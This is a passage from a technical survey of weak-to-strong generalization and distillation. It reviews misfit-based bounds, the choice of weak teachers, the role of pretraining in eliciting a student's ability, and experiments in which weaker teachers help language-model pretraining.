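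In another example, the teacher has too few features to learn the faint part. No stopping time lets the student improve on the teacher by more than a constant factor, because the teacher's labels contain almost no information about that part. Early stopping can remove errors that the teacher adds, but it can't teach the student the faint part. A student that learns it must have done so elsewhere, for example in pretraining.

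Similar filtering appears in other simple models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse linear regression in which the teacher learns from noisy data, one example at a time. This training adds random errors across many weak patterns, and the student reduces these errors while keeping the strong patterns. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove a more direct result for nonlinear students, under certain conditions on the data. If the student has abundant weak labels and its training stops at the right point, it predicts the true answer on every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled.

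None of these results gives developers a way to find the right stopping point without true labels. Burns and colleagues also needed true labels when they stopped early on preference data.

### From squared error to classification

The bound of Charikar and colleagues covers numerical predictions with squared error, whereas language models usually train with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to other losses. The key step in the original proof is an inequality for projections, a relative of Pythagoras's theorem. The same inequality holds for a whole family of measures called Bregman divergences, which includes both squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With q and p as before, and y now standing for the true probabilities, the bound averaged over the inputs is

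CE(y, p) ≤ CE(y, q) − KL(p ‖ q)

As before, the student must be able to represent the truth, and its reachable set must be convex. The theorem now also requires the student to minimize KL(p ‖ q). Ordinary distillation minimizes KL(q ‖ p) instead, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Convexity is also harder to satisfy, and even logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, fails to satisfy it. Its probability of "yes" follows an S-shaped curve as the evidence increases. Averaging two steep S-shaped curves that rise at different points gives a curve that rises in two steps, which no single S-shaped curve can match.

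Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by making the student a weighted average of k logistic classifiers that all use the same frozen features. The bound then holds up to an extra error proportional to √(c/k), where c is the number of classes, as long as regularization keeps the classifiers' probabilities from getting too close to 0 or 1. With 100 classifiers, √(c/k) is 0.14 for two classes but 3.2 for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, so the guarantee probably means little for ImageNet. The theorem also concerns only the loss, so a student can satisfy it without getting more answers right.

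*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result for classification without assuming convexity. It shows that the student's error differs from the teacher's, in either direction, by at most a constant times √misfit. A student that imitates its teacher closely therefore can't be much better or much worse than it, but one that differs a lot could be either.

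They prove a similar result for calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On a scale from 0 to 2, the calibration errors of student and teacher differ by at most 2√(1 − e^(−misfit)). Even a misfit of 0.01 allows a difference of about 0.2, so this guarantee is loose unless the imitation is almost exact.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes both of the original assumptions. It averages over all the teachers and students that random training could have produced, instead of following one of each. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two equally likely teachers would predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. A student that predicts 11, the average of the two teachers, in both cases has a squared error of 1. Its misfit with either teacher is 9, which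 equals its improvement from 10 to 1.

In general, for squared error, they prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2√(student's error × gap)

The gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to that student. It is zero in the example, so the correction disappears. But a student that guessed at random would have a large misfit and a large gap, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The correction term replaces the old assumptions without removing the difficulty, because it includes the student's unknown error and an average over teachers that nobody trained.

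Xu and colleagues prove that the gap vanishes in one case, where a very wide student learns by ridge regression from fewer labels than the data has dimensions. The misfit stays above zero, so the student must improve. But as the number of dimensions grows, the part of the predictions that all the teachers share shrinks to zero, leaving only their individual noise. The student therefore improves mostly by reproducing less noise, and the example doesn't show that the student can separate noise from a substantial signal.

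### Which teacher suits a given student?

The misfit bound compares one student with one teacher, but a developer may have several teachers and need to choose among them or combine their labels. Li and Cai study this choice with an exact formula instead of an inequality. The formula applies to linear learners, for which training on a mixture of two teachers' labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each teacher separately.

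Suppose that the truth is f and that the teacher's labels are f + e, where e is its error. Training turns any labels into a student, and T stands for that operation. From true labels the student would learn Tf and would miss b = f − Tf. From the teacher's labels it learns Tf + Te. Its error is therefore Te − b, and squaring that gives

student's squared error = |b|² + |Te|² − 2⟨b, Te⟩

Here |·|² is an average square and ⟨·,·⟩ is an average product. The first term is the error the student would have even with true labels. The second is the part of the teacher's error that the student learns. When the student is a projection, the last term is zero because b is orthogonal to everything the student can represent, including Te. When training shrinks its targets, the last term can reduce the error, as it does for the learner that always halves its target.

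The formula shows why a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine its value. If a teacher has a squared error of 5, a projection student's error can be anywhere from the clean-label error to 5 above it, depending on the direction of the teacher's errors. The first teacher in the two-direction example has a squared error of 5, of which its student inherits only 1. A teacher whose error is 1.5 along u and 0 along v is more accurate, with a squared error of 2.25, but its student inherits all of it.

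Choosing the teacher whose student improves on it the most would also be a mistake. A teacher with errors of 2 along u and 10 along v has a squared error of 104. Its student reduces that by 100 but still has a squared error of 4, which is higher than that of the student of either teacher above.

The same problem affects mixtures. A common approach gives more weight to more accurate teachers, but this can nearly discard a teacher whose errors are large in directions that the student would have filtered out. Li and Cai construct pairs of teachers for which this approach leaves arbitrarily many times as much avoidable error as the best weights would. (The ratio is unlimited because the best weights leave almost no avoidable error. The absolute loss stays bounded.)

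Li and Cai prove that comparing teachers and their students on unlabeled data cannot, in general, identify the best teacher. Their example uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. Teacher 1 predicts 2u + z + v and teacher 2 predicts −2u + z − v. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v. Both teachers and both students make the same predictions in either case, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which truth is correct.

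| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best share for teacher 1 in a mixture | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The student of teacher 1 has a misfit of 1 in both cases, since it drops only the v. It is worse than its teacher by 1 in one case and better by 3 in the other. The misfit bound doesn't apply, because the student can't represent the v in the truth. Any method that uses only unlabeled data will misjudge whether the student is better or worse than its teacher at least half the time in one of the two cases.

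A few clean labels can settle the matter, because very little information is missing. For two students s₁ and s₂,

error of s₁ − error of s₂ = |s₁|² − |s₂|² − 2⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩

Unlabeled data is enough to compute every term on the right except the average product of the truth and the difference between the two students' predictions. In the example, this average is 2 for one truth and −2 for the other. A developer can estimate it by multiplying each clean label by that difference and averaging the results.

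With m teachers, there are at most m − 1 such quantities to estimate, however many features the student has. If the labels have an average square of at most 1, five teachers and 400 clean labels give a mixture whose expected error is at most 4/400, or 0.01, above that of the best mixture. Checking whether a student beats its teacher is a separate question, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many. In simulations that made multiple checks at once, about 100 labels were enough when the checks were duplicates. Unrelated checks needed more, from 175 labels for two checks to 749 for 256.

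A developer with clean labels could also train the student directly on them instead of using the weak teachers. For idealized Gaussian data, Li and Cai find that the weak teachers are worth using when clean labels are scarce compared with the complexity of the target. Suppose the target has an effective complexity of 100 dimensions, choosing the mixture requires estimating 4 quantities, the best mixture has an avoidable error of 0.1, and the label noise variance is 1. The weak teachers then help up to roughly (100 − 4)/0.1, or 960, clean labels. Beyond that, the mixture's avoidable error is larger than the reduction in estimation error from having fewer quantities to estimate.

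These results assume that the loss is squared error and that every teacher's labels go through the same linear learner. This covers a linear layer on frozen features, kernel ridge regression and early stopping at a fixed time, but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network or retuning the regularization for each teacher. The experiments are all synthetic. In one of them, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when errors were concentrated in particular directions and 0.70 when they were spread evenly. We don't yet know whether real teachers' errors are closer to the concentrated or the even case.

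### How well does misfit predict real gains?

Fine-tuned language models violate most of the assumptions in these theorems. Fine-tuning changes the features as well as the final layer, so the reachable set is neither fixed nor convex. The student usually can't represent the truth exactly, and it trains on a limited set of labels, usually with the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one the theorems assume. It is therefore useful to test whether misfit still correlates with improvement when the proofs don't apply.

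In simulations, Charikar and colleagues trained linear layers on 100 artificial tasks and found that the student's gain over its teacher almost exactly equaled the misfit, a measure of how much the student disagrees with the teacher. This remained true when they added a nonlinear function after the linear layer, which makes the set of functions the student can learn non-convex.

Their results on real data are less exact. The student was a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) pretrained on molecules, the teachers were eight much smaller transformers, and the task was to predict chemical properties from three datasets. Subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error should give an upper limit on the student's error, apart from the correction terms. They suggest choosing the student with the lowest limit.

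| Dataset | Lowest predicted limit | That student's actual error | Best of the eight students | Worst of the eight students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 3.44 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 10.45 |

The rule picked the best student on two datasets and the fourth best on the third, so misfit was useful for ranking students, but it predicted the size of their errors poorly. Two of the predicted limits are negative, which is impossible for a squared error. In the reported averages, all 24 students had higher errors than their predicted limits, so misfit consistently overstated the gain.

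Mulgund and Pabbaraju found the same pattern with language models. They used the smallest GPT-2 model as the teacher and three larger ones as students, and trained only the final layers, using the reversed loss. On all four datasets, larger students had more misfit and a lower test loss, but the misfit was always larger than the gain. They attributed much of this difference to the students' inability to match the truth, since the students had a substantial test loss even when trained on true labels. When they measured error against the predictions of the best clean-label student instead of the truth, gain and misfit matched much more closely. This supports the theory's explanation of the mismatch, but it also means that misfit mostly predicts how much closer the student gets to its own clean-label version, which may itself be wrong.

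Xu and colleagues fully fine-tuned models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families. Their analysis suggested that reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of teacher and student in the loss, would suit uncertain teachers. Ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities, so a label of 51% to 49% gives it almost nothing to learn. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student puts all of its probability on the teacher's top answer, even if the teacher only slightly prefers that answer. When Xu and colleagues made the teachers' labels almost uniform, students trained with the reverse loss stayed accurate while the others quickly got worse.

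With unaltered labels, the reverse loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on one preference dataset, by up to 1.4 points, but worse for five of the six on another, by up to 1.1 points. Using the reverse loss only for the examples on which the teacher was least confident beat ordinary cross-entropy for all twelve combinations of model pair and dataset, though often by only a few tenths of a point.

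They also trained several teachers on separate parts of the data and averaged their labels, to approximate the average teacher in their theory. As predicted, students of the averaged teachers had a lower test loss than students of single teachers, mainly because their errors varied less between training runs. But this random variation was a small part of the students' error. Most of the error was systematic, meaning that it persisted whichever sample of data the teacher had learned from, and this part shrank most as students got larger. Filtering out a teacher's random errors can't explain that improvement. The larger students must have been less prone to the systematic errors, either because their features made those errors harder to express or because pretraining had taught them something closer to the right answer.

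## What must the student already know?

Pretraining may explain much of a strong student's advantage over its weak teacher. On this view, the student already has the ability to do the task, and the weak labels mostly identify which task to do. Researchers call this elicitation.

A student that already has the right rule among its candidates may need little information from the labels. Suppose pretraining has left the student with 1,000 candidate rules for answering yes-or-no questions, one of which is always correct. The teacher's labels agree with the right rule 70% of the time and with each of the others 50% of the time. If the student picks the rule that agrees with the labels most often, 300 labels are almost certain to be enough, and a teacher with 70% accuracy produces a perfect student. But this works only if the right rule is among the candidates and no wrong rule fits the labels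 better. For example, a rule that reproduced the teacher's labels, including its mistakes, would be chosen over the right one.

### An easy skill and a hard one

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a teacher and a student that each have part of what a task requires. Moniri and Hassani's example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and grammar that are easy to learn but specific to that language, as well as logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks.

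In their model, each input x is a long list of random numbers, and the true answer is a sum of two parts:

y = f(e·x) + g(h·x)

Here e and h are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and e·x is the position of x along e. A network has begun to learn a skill when its weights point partly in that skill's direction. The direction e is easy to learn because f has an overall upward or downward trend, and h is hard because g has none. For example, f(z) could be z and g(z) could be z² − 1.

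The teacher starts with random weights and takes one training step on true labels. This step moves its weights roughly towards the average of y times x. In the example, the component of this average along e is the average of z × z, which is 1. The component along h is the average of (z² − 1) × z, which is 0 because positive and negative values of z cancel. The teacher therefore learns e but not h, although the labels depend on both.

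The student's weights already point partly along h, because many of its pretraining tasks required that skill. The student then takes one training step on the teacher's labels. The labels have a trend along e, so the step adds e to the weights, but it is too small to erase h. Moniri and Hassani prove that the weights are then aligned with both directions.

They also warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget h. Those labels contain almost no information about h, so a student that matched them perfectly would have to stop using it. In the example, a teacher that has learned only e has a squared error of at least 2, and a student that has learned only h has an error of at least 1. Combining the two perfectly would reduce the error to 0, but a student that ended up imitating the teacher would have an error of 2 or more, which is worse than before training.

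The theorem covers only a single training step and the direction of the weights, so it doesn't prove that the student's predictions are more accurate than the teacher's. A separate analysis compares their errors in ridge regression, where the student's pretraining has singled out one direction, whose correlation with the true direction is ζ. The benefit of pretraining is proportional to ζ², so halving the correlation leaves a quarter of the benefit. In simulations where the teacher used the best possible penalty, students with a high ζ could beat the teacher, but students with a low ζ never did.

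### When the student knows only roughly where to look

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less knowledge at the start. Their reward is a sum over several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to an s-dimensional subspace, but the student still has to find the direction within it. The teacher is a small network that specializes in one of the tasks. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in that task's subspace, gets the teacher's scores for them, and trains on a transformed version of those scores.

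Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the student's neurons for the task align with the right direction after about s^1.5 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, regardless of the total number of dimensions, d. For the values in their simulation, d = 1,024 and s = 128, this formula gives about 1,400 steps. The corresponding formula for training the teacher on true labels gives more than 100 million.

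After 10,000 steps in the simulation, the neurons that started with enough alignment to the target direction had reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for a second, related task stayed aligned with their own direction at about 1.0. With standard fine-tuning on true labels, the target neurons had not yet settled after 20 million steps, and the second task's neurons had turned towards the target direction, reaching an alignment of about 0.8 with it and losing their original skill.

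The student with a teacher chose relevant inputs and transformed its labels, while standard fine-tuning used inputs from the whole space and didn't transform its labels, so the comparison isn't evidence that weak labels are better than true ones. The theorem requires a teacher that is already accurate on its own task. The student surpasses the teacher by learning that task while keeping other skills the teacher never had. The theory explains how a student can learn from a specialist without forgetting those skills, but not how it could become better than the specialist at the specialist's own task.

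### What happens without pretraining?

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how close the student must start to a single hard direction. In their model, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. This helps only if that direction is strong enough to detect and close to the one the task depends on.

Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. In d dimensions, that direction's correlation with the truth is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that such a student makes essentially no progress, even on true labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. If the student instead starts within a certain angle of the truth, training moves it closer until the teacher's errors offset any further progress.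 Part of the remaining squared distance is proportional to the square of the teacher's bias, so halving the bias reduces that part to a quarter.

The angle doesn't shrink as dimensions are added, unlike the correlation of a random start. For three example functions, the proof guarantees only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, but simulations suggest that about 50 degrees can be enough. The theorem limits the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it with the teacher's. In this model the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, which would bring its training loss to zero, so any advantage is likely to be temporary. In long simulations, students drifted back towards the teacher's error.

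The simulations also show why the student's starting point matters when judging improvement. The teacher's correlation with the truth was 0.5. Students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 beat the teacher, but they had started ahead of it, and a student that started at 0.1 never beat it. In a more informative run, the student started slightly worse than its teacher and still finished better, as long as the learning rate was neither too low nor too high.

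Yao and colleagues then tested real language models, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different points during pretraining. They trained each version on labels from a teacher model of about 1 billion parameters, which predicted whether one reply was more helpful or more harmless than another. Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to beat the teacher. Later versions improved steadily and then levelled off, and OLMo followed the same pattern.

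They also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each version's internal activations, using true labels. Over the first 50 versions, the probe's accuracy explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. For Pythia, probe accuracy was a much better predictor than the model's general evaluation loss, but for OLMo on helpfulness the two were equally good.

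These results are good evidence that the student needs relevant features, but weaker evidence about how weak labels teach the student to use them. The students were linear classifiers on frozen activations, so it isn't surprising that a linear probe predicted their accuracy. Early versions would probably have done badly with true labels too. Comparing each version's accuracy after training on weak labels with its accuracy after training on true labels would show whether pretraining also helps a student recover more of what it could learn.

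### When teacher and student know different things

In the model of Moniri and Hassani, the teacher contributes something that the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests whether such complementary knowledge matters in practice. Goel and colleagues first needed a measure of how similarly two models behave. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models with 90% accuracy, for instance, are both right 81% of the time. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

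similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Suppose the two models give the right answer average probabilities of 70% and 60% on questions with four options. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 for the right answer plus 0.3 × 0.4 / 3 for the wrong ones, or 0.46. If the models actually agree 60% of the time, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.26. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

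Goel and colleagues paired four teachers with three students and trained the student in each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. Students gained more when the teacher was less similar to the untrained student; the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a teacher that is further ahead of it in accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but means that similarity explains only about 12% of the remaining variation.

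Goel and colleagues ask how a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% could produce a student with 75%. They pose this as a puzzle and don't report it as a result, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both models get 45 right, only the teacher gets another 25 right, and only the student gets another 15 right. Together they answer 85 questions correctly. A student that keeps the 45 shared answers, learns 20 from the teacher and retains 10 of its own reaches 75. If the teacher had already answered correctly every question that the student did, their combined total would be only 70, and any further gain would have to come from ability that the student's initial answers didn't show.

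To separate these sources, Goel and colleagues compared each teacher-trained student with a copy trained on true labels. When the teacher was wrong and the copy was right, the teacher-trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. When the teacher was right and the copy was wrong, the teacher-trained student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge from the teacher.

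The average accuracies imply that about 10 in every 100 test questions were of the first kind and 3 were of the second. Elicitation would then account for roughly seven correct answers and the teacher's extra knowledge for about one. Even that one is uncertain, because the tasks have yes-or-no answers and a second copy trained on true labels would probably also get some of those questions right by chance.

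Complementary knowledge may also become rarer. Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for chance. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, a student will have less to learn from another model's labels, and other models will be less likely to detect the student's mistakes. But these are correlations, and testing for a causal effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

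### Could the student just be filtering noise?

A student can also improve by removing noise from its teacher's labels, which doesn't require pretraining. Oliveira and Paquette's wide random-feature networks outperform their teachers without it. In Moniri and Hassani's simplest ridge regression setting, a student with no better features than its teacher outperforms it by using more regularization, but only if the teacher used too little. Yao and colleagues claim that pretraining is necessary, but they limit this claim to large language models and accept that gains like these are possible.

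Filtering still works only if the truth lies in patterns that the student learns before the teacher's errors. In random-feature networks, the architecture determines those patterns. With the common ReLU activation, the student can't learn a purely cubic pattern from any labels, and with tanh it can learn only patterns of odd degree. In a language model, pretraining probably plays the same role by making meaningful distinctions easier to learn than the teacher's peculiar mistakes. The two explanations therefore overlap, but it remains unclear whether the student mostly removes errors from the teacher's signal or adds knowledge that the signal lacks.

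Right answers where the teacher was wrong can't settle this, since filtering random errors would produce them too. Two other observations are more informative:

- Burns and colleagues found that a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt worked as well for their largest students as fine-tuning on a whole dataset. A few examples are too few to average out much noise, so this favours elicitation.
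- Similarity between the teacher and the untrained student predicts some of the gain even after controlling for accuracy. If students only filtered noise, there would be less reason to expect their initial answers to matter.

Xu and colleagues' theory supports filtering instead, because its students gain by approximating an average over possible teachers, which partly cancels out the errors that vary between teachers. For large pretrained language models, the evidence on balance suggests that elicitation is the main source of improvement, but it doesn't show how much filtering adds. A more direct test would be to retrain the teacher several times, select the questions it always gets wrong in the same way, and check whether students answer them correctly only after enough pretraining.

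### Tasks the student knows nothing about

If the student has no relevant knowledge, weak labels are just noisy training data. The student can learn the part of the task that the labels capture and perhaps filter out some of the teacher's errors, but it can't recover the part they leave out. In the example with e and h, a student that started without h would have a squared error of at least 2, the same lower limit as its teacher.

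On a hard enough task, the student may know too little to learn much from its teacher. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, a poorly pretrained student learned little even from a very good teacher. Rahman and colleagues may have found a real example in graph puzzles, where a Qwen model tolerated fewer wrong answers than in mathematics. But relevant knowledge isn't always enough. The student models in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments had seen many games in pretraining and still gained little from much weaker teachers.

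More training on relevant text may supply some of the missing knowledge without any labels. This could be why students in Burns and colleagues' preference experiments did better after first training on the text of the replies. Awano and Suzuki suggest that such training focuses the student on the right part of the input space, but warn that it could also pull neurons away from other skills. Before any weak-label training, a developer can find out whether a student has relevant knowledge by fitting a linear probe or trying a few prompts. Both checks need some reliable labels, which may be hardest to get on the tasks where people most need a weak teacher.

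## Can a weaker teacher improve training from scratch?

A student that starts from random weights has no existing ability for a weak teacher to draw out. Born-again networks, which also train from scratch, can still benefit from a teacher, but that teacher has the same architecture as the student. Language-model pretraining is a harder test for a weaker teacher because the training text itself supplies the correct next word for every prediction. The teacher has to add something the text doesn't provide.

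### Results for 24 teachers

Lu and Liu ran the most detailed test, with Llama-style models. They trained their 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of the 24 teachers and six values of α from 0.2 to 1, and compared it with the run without a teacher on three measures:

- perplexity on unseen text from the training collection, which consists of educational web pages;
- average perplexity on 11 other collections, including code, mathematics, news and court cases;
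- average accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks, the "downstream" tasks.

The table shows the percentage improvement for some of the teachers. Positive numbers mean lower perplexity or higher accuracy. The value of α is the one that gave the best average over all 27 tests.

| Teacher's size and training tokens | α | Training collection | Other text | Downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10 billion | 0.2 | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
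| 0.7B, 30 billion | 0.2 | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B, 50 billion | 0.2 | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7B, 300 billion | 0.6 | −0.3% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 10 billion | 0.2 | −1.4% | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| 1.7B, 50 billion | 0.2 | +1.0% | +3.0% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion | 0.6 | +3.3% | +7.6% | +3.2% |
| 8B, 30 billion | 0.6 | +3.2% | +4.7% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 300 billion | 0.8 | +4.0% | +6.6% | +2.8% |

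The least trained small teachers hurt the student on every measure. With somewhat more training, a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher made the student worse on the training collection but better on some other measures. The clearest case of a weaker teacher helping is the one trained on 50 billion tokens, the same number as the student. It predicts all 12 text collections worse than the student does when trained without a teacher, yet it improved the student's predictions on text outside the training collection by 1.6%.

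The small teacher trained on 300 billion tokens produced a larger gain, but it had six times as much training text as the student and predicted some kinds of text better. On a set of multilingual questions, its perplexity was 8.4, compared with 12.1 for the student trained without a teacher, so the student's 16% improvement on those questions didn't come from a weaker model.

Small teachers harmed larger students more than smaller ones. When teacher and student both trained on 50 billion tokens, a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher worsened an 8-billion-parameter student's fit to the training collection by 3.2%. Downstream accuracy fell by 0.3%, but perplexity on other text improved by 1.4%.

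### Could the small gains be noise?

Lu and Liu mainly report results with the best α chosen separately for each measure, which favours distillation. Choosing one α for all the tests reduces some of the gains. The downstream gain from the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, and the gain from the smallest teacher trained on 100 billion tokens falls from 0.7% to 0.1%. The 1.3% gain from the smallest teacher trained on 30 billion tokens doesn't change, because α = 0.2 was best on all three measures.

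That gain is still weak evidence because it is an average of relative changes. The student's average accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 40.3%. Three benchmarks where the student scores close to chance account for the whole net gain. On one of these, CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.6%, which counts as a 9.1% improvement, although guessing would score 20%. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, where the student does much better than chance, it lost about two points.

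Lu and Liu don't report repeated runs, but their tables include two pairs of models with the same size and training budget but different random seeds. One pair scored 39.9% and 40.1% on the downstream tasks, and the other scored 42.2% and 42.9%. If these differences are typical, the best of six equally good runs would score nearly half a point above their average by chance. Choosing a single α doesn't remove this bias, because the choice still uses the test results. The distilled students share a seed and data order, which may reduce the noise, but a gain of 0.2 points is too small to rely on.

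The improvement on other text is more convincing. The matched pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models differed by only about 0.2% on average over the 11 collections, though by 5.5% on one collection of code. Lu and Liu also trained students on 300 billion tokens with α fixed at 0.2, which rules out a lucky choice of α. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same training budget improved perplexity on other text by 2.4% and downstream accuracy by 0.3%, but worsened the fit to the training collection by 0.8%. The smaller teacher's benefit on other text was only 0.2% with a different model design and much less training.

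### Why weaker teachers need a smaller share

A teacher can be useful even when true labels are plentiful, because each label shows only one of the words that could have come next. Labels are right on average, but they can differ each time the same context appears. A teacher's probabilities are steadier but biased, so mixing them with the labels reduces the variance and adds some bias.

Suppose that a certain word follows a phrase half of the time and that the student sees the phrase 25 times. If it estimates the word's probability from those examples alone, its expected squared error is V = 0.5 × 0.5/25, or 0.01. If the teacher's probability is wrong by B and the teacher has a share α, the expected squared error becomes

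(1 − α)² × V + α² × B²

This is lowest when α = V/(V + B²).

| Teacher's error, B | Best α | Student's error at the best α | Student's error at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

The worst of these teachers reduces the student's error by a fifth if its share, α, is small, but quadruples the error if the student ignores the true labels. More data also lowers the best α. If the student sees the phrase 100 times, the best α for the middle teacher falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

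A real language model doesn't learn each phrase separately, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on a language model's error with the same trade-off. One term is proportional to α times the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. Another depends on how much the loss varies between training sequences, and it shrinks as α rises.

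The pretraining results fit this account. The best α was usually 0.2 for weak teachers and between 0.6 and 1 for strong ones. In the calculation, any teacher helps if its share is small enough. Lu and Liu did not test any α between 0 and 0.2, so a smaller share might have prevented some of the harm from their weakest teachers.

Copying the teacher alone usually did worse than mixing, and with weak teachers it did much worse. The next table shows perplexities on the training collection, where the student reaches 12.2 without a teacher. The students' figures are calculated from the reported percentage changes, and the last column uses the α chosen for this measure.

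| Teacher's size and training tokens | Teacher | Student, teacher only (α = 1) | Student, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10 billion | 21.2 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.7B, 30 billion | 16.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| 0.7B, 50 billion | 14.9 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| 1.7B, 50 billion | 12.1 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| 8B, 50 billion | 9.1 | 11.8 | 11.7 |

Students that learned only from the three small teachers performed slightly better than those teachers. Measured by perplexity, their performance gap recovered (PGR) was between 0.03 and 0.08, while large pretrained students often exceed 0.5 when fine-tuned on weak labels for language tasks. This supports the view that pretraining provides most of the advantage in the fine-tuning experiments. Without pretraining, a student can filter out little of its teacher's error and needs true data to do better.

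Lu and Liu also looked at which tokens improved, using about 500,000 tokens for each model. At each teacher's best α, perplexity improved by 4% to 12% on the tokens where the student trained without a teacher was most uncertain, and by at most about 1% on the easiest. They argue that this rules out the kind of regularization that label smoothing provides, which should help most where a model is overconfident. The result does count against uniform smoothing, but it doesn't show that the teacher supplied new knowledge, because labels are also noisiest where many continuations are plausible.

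In a second test, Lu and Liu checked whether the correct token was among the ten that the teacher rated most likely, and whether it was among the top ten for a student trained without a teacher. Distillation improved the student's perplexity by 30% to 40% on tokens that were only in the teacher's top ten, and worsened it by 55% to 65% on tokens that were only in the unaided student's. They conclude that true labels help by limiting this second effect. The test probably exaggerates both effects, because a second student trained without a teacher would also tend to do better than the first on tokens selected because the first missed them, and worse on tokens selected because the first got them right.

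### Why the strongest teacher is not always the best

Making a teacher better can eventually make its student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. In Lu and Liu's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's downstream accuracy most after training on 30 billion tokens, by 4.3%, but by only 2.8% after 300 billion. With α chosen for performance on other text, the benefit peaked at 8.9% after 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2% after 300 billion. The best α for downstream tasks rose from 0.4 to 1.0 as the teacher trained longer, then fell to 0.8, perhaps because the student needed to rely on the teacher less.

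The downstream decline could be noise, because it is only about 0.4 points in raw accuracy, less than the gap within one of the matched pairs. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using the teacher's probabilities alone (α = 1) to train the students, and measured how well the students predicted unseen text. As teachers improved, students matched them less closely. At first the benefit of a better teacher outweighed the poorer match, but beyond a certain point the students' predictions got worse.

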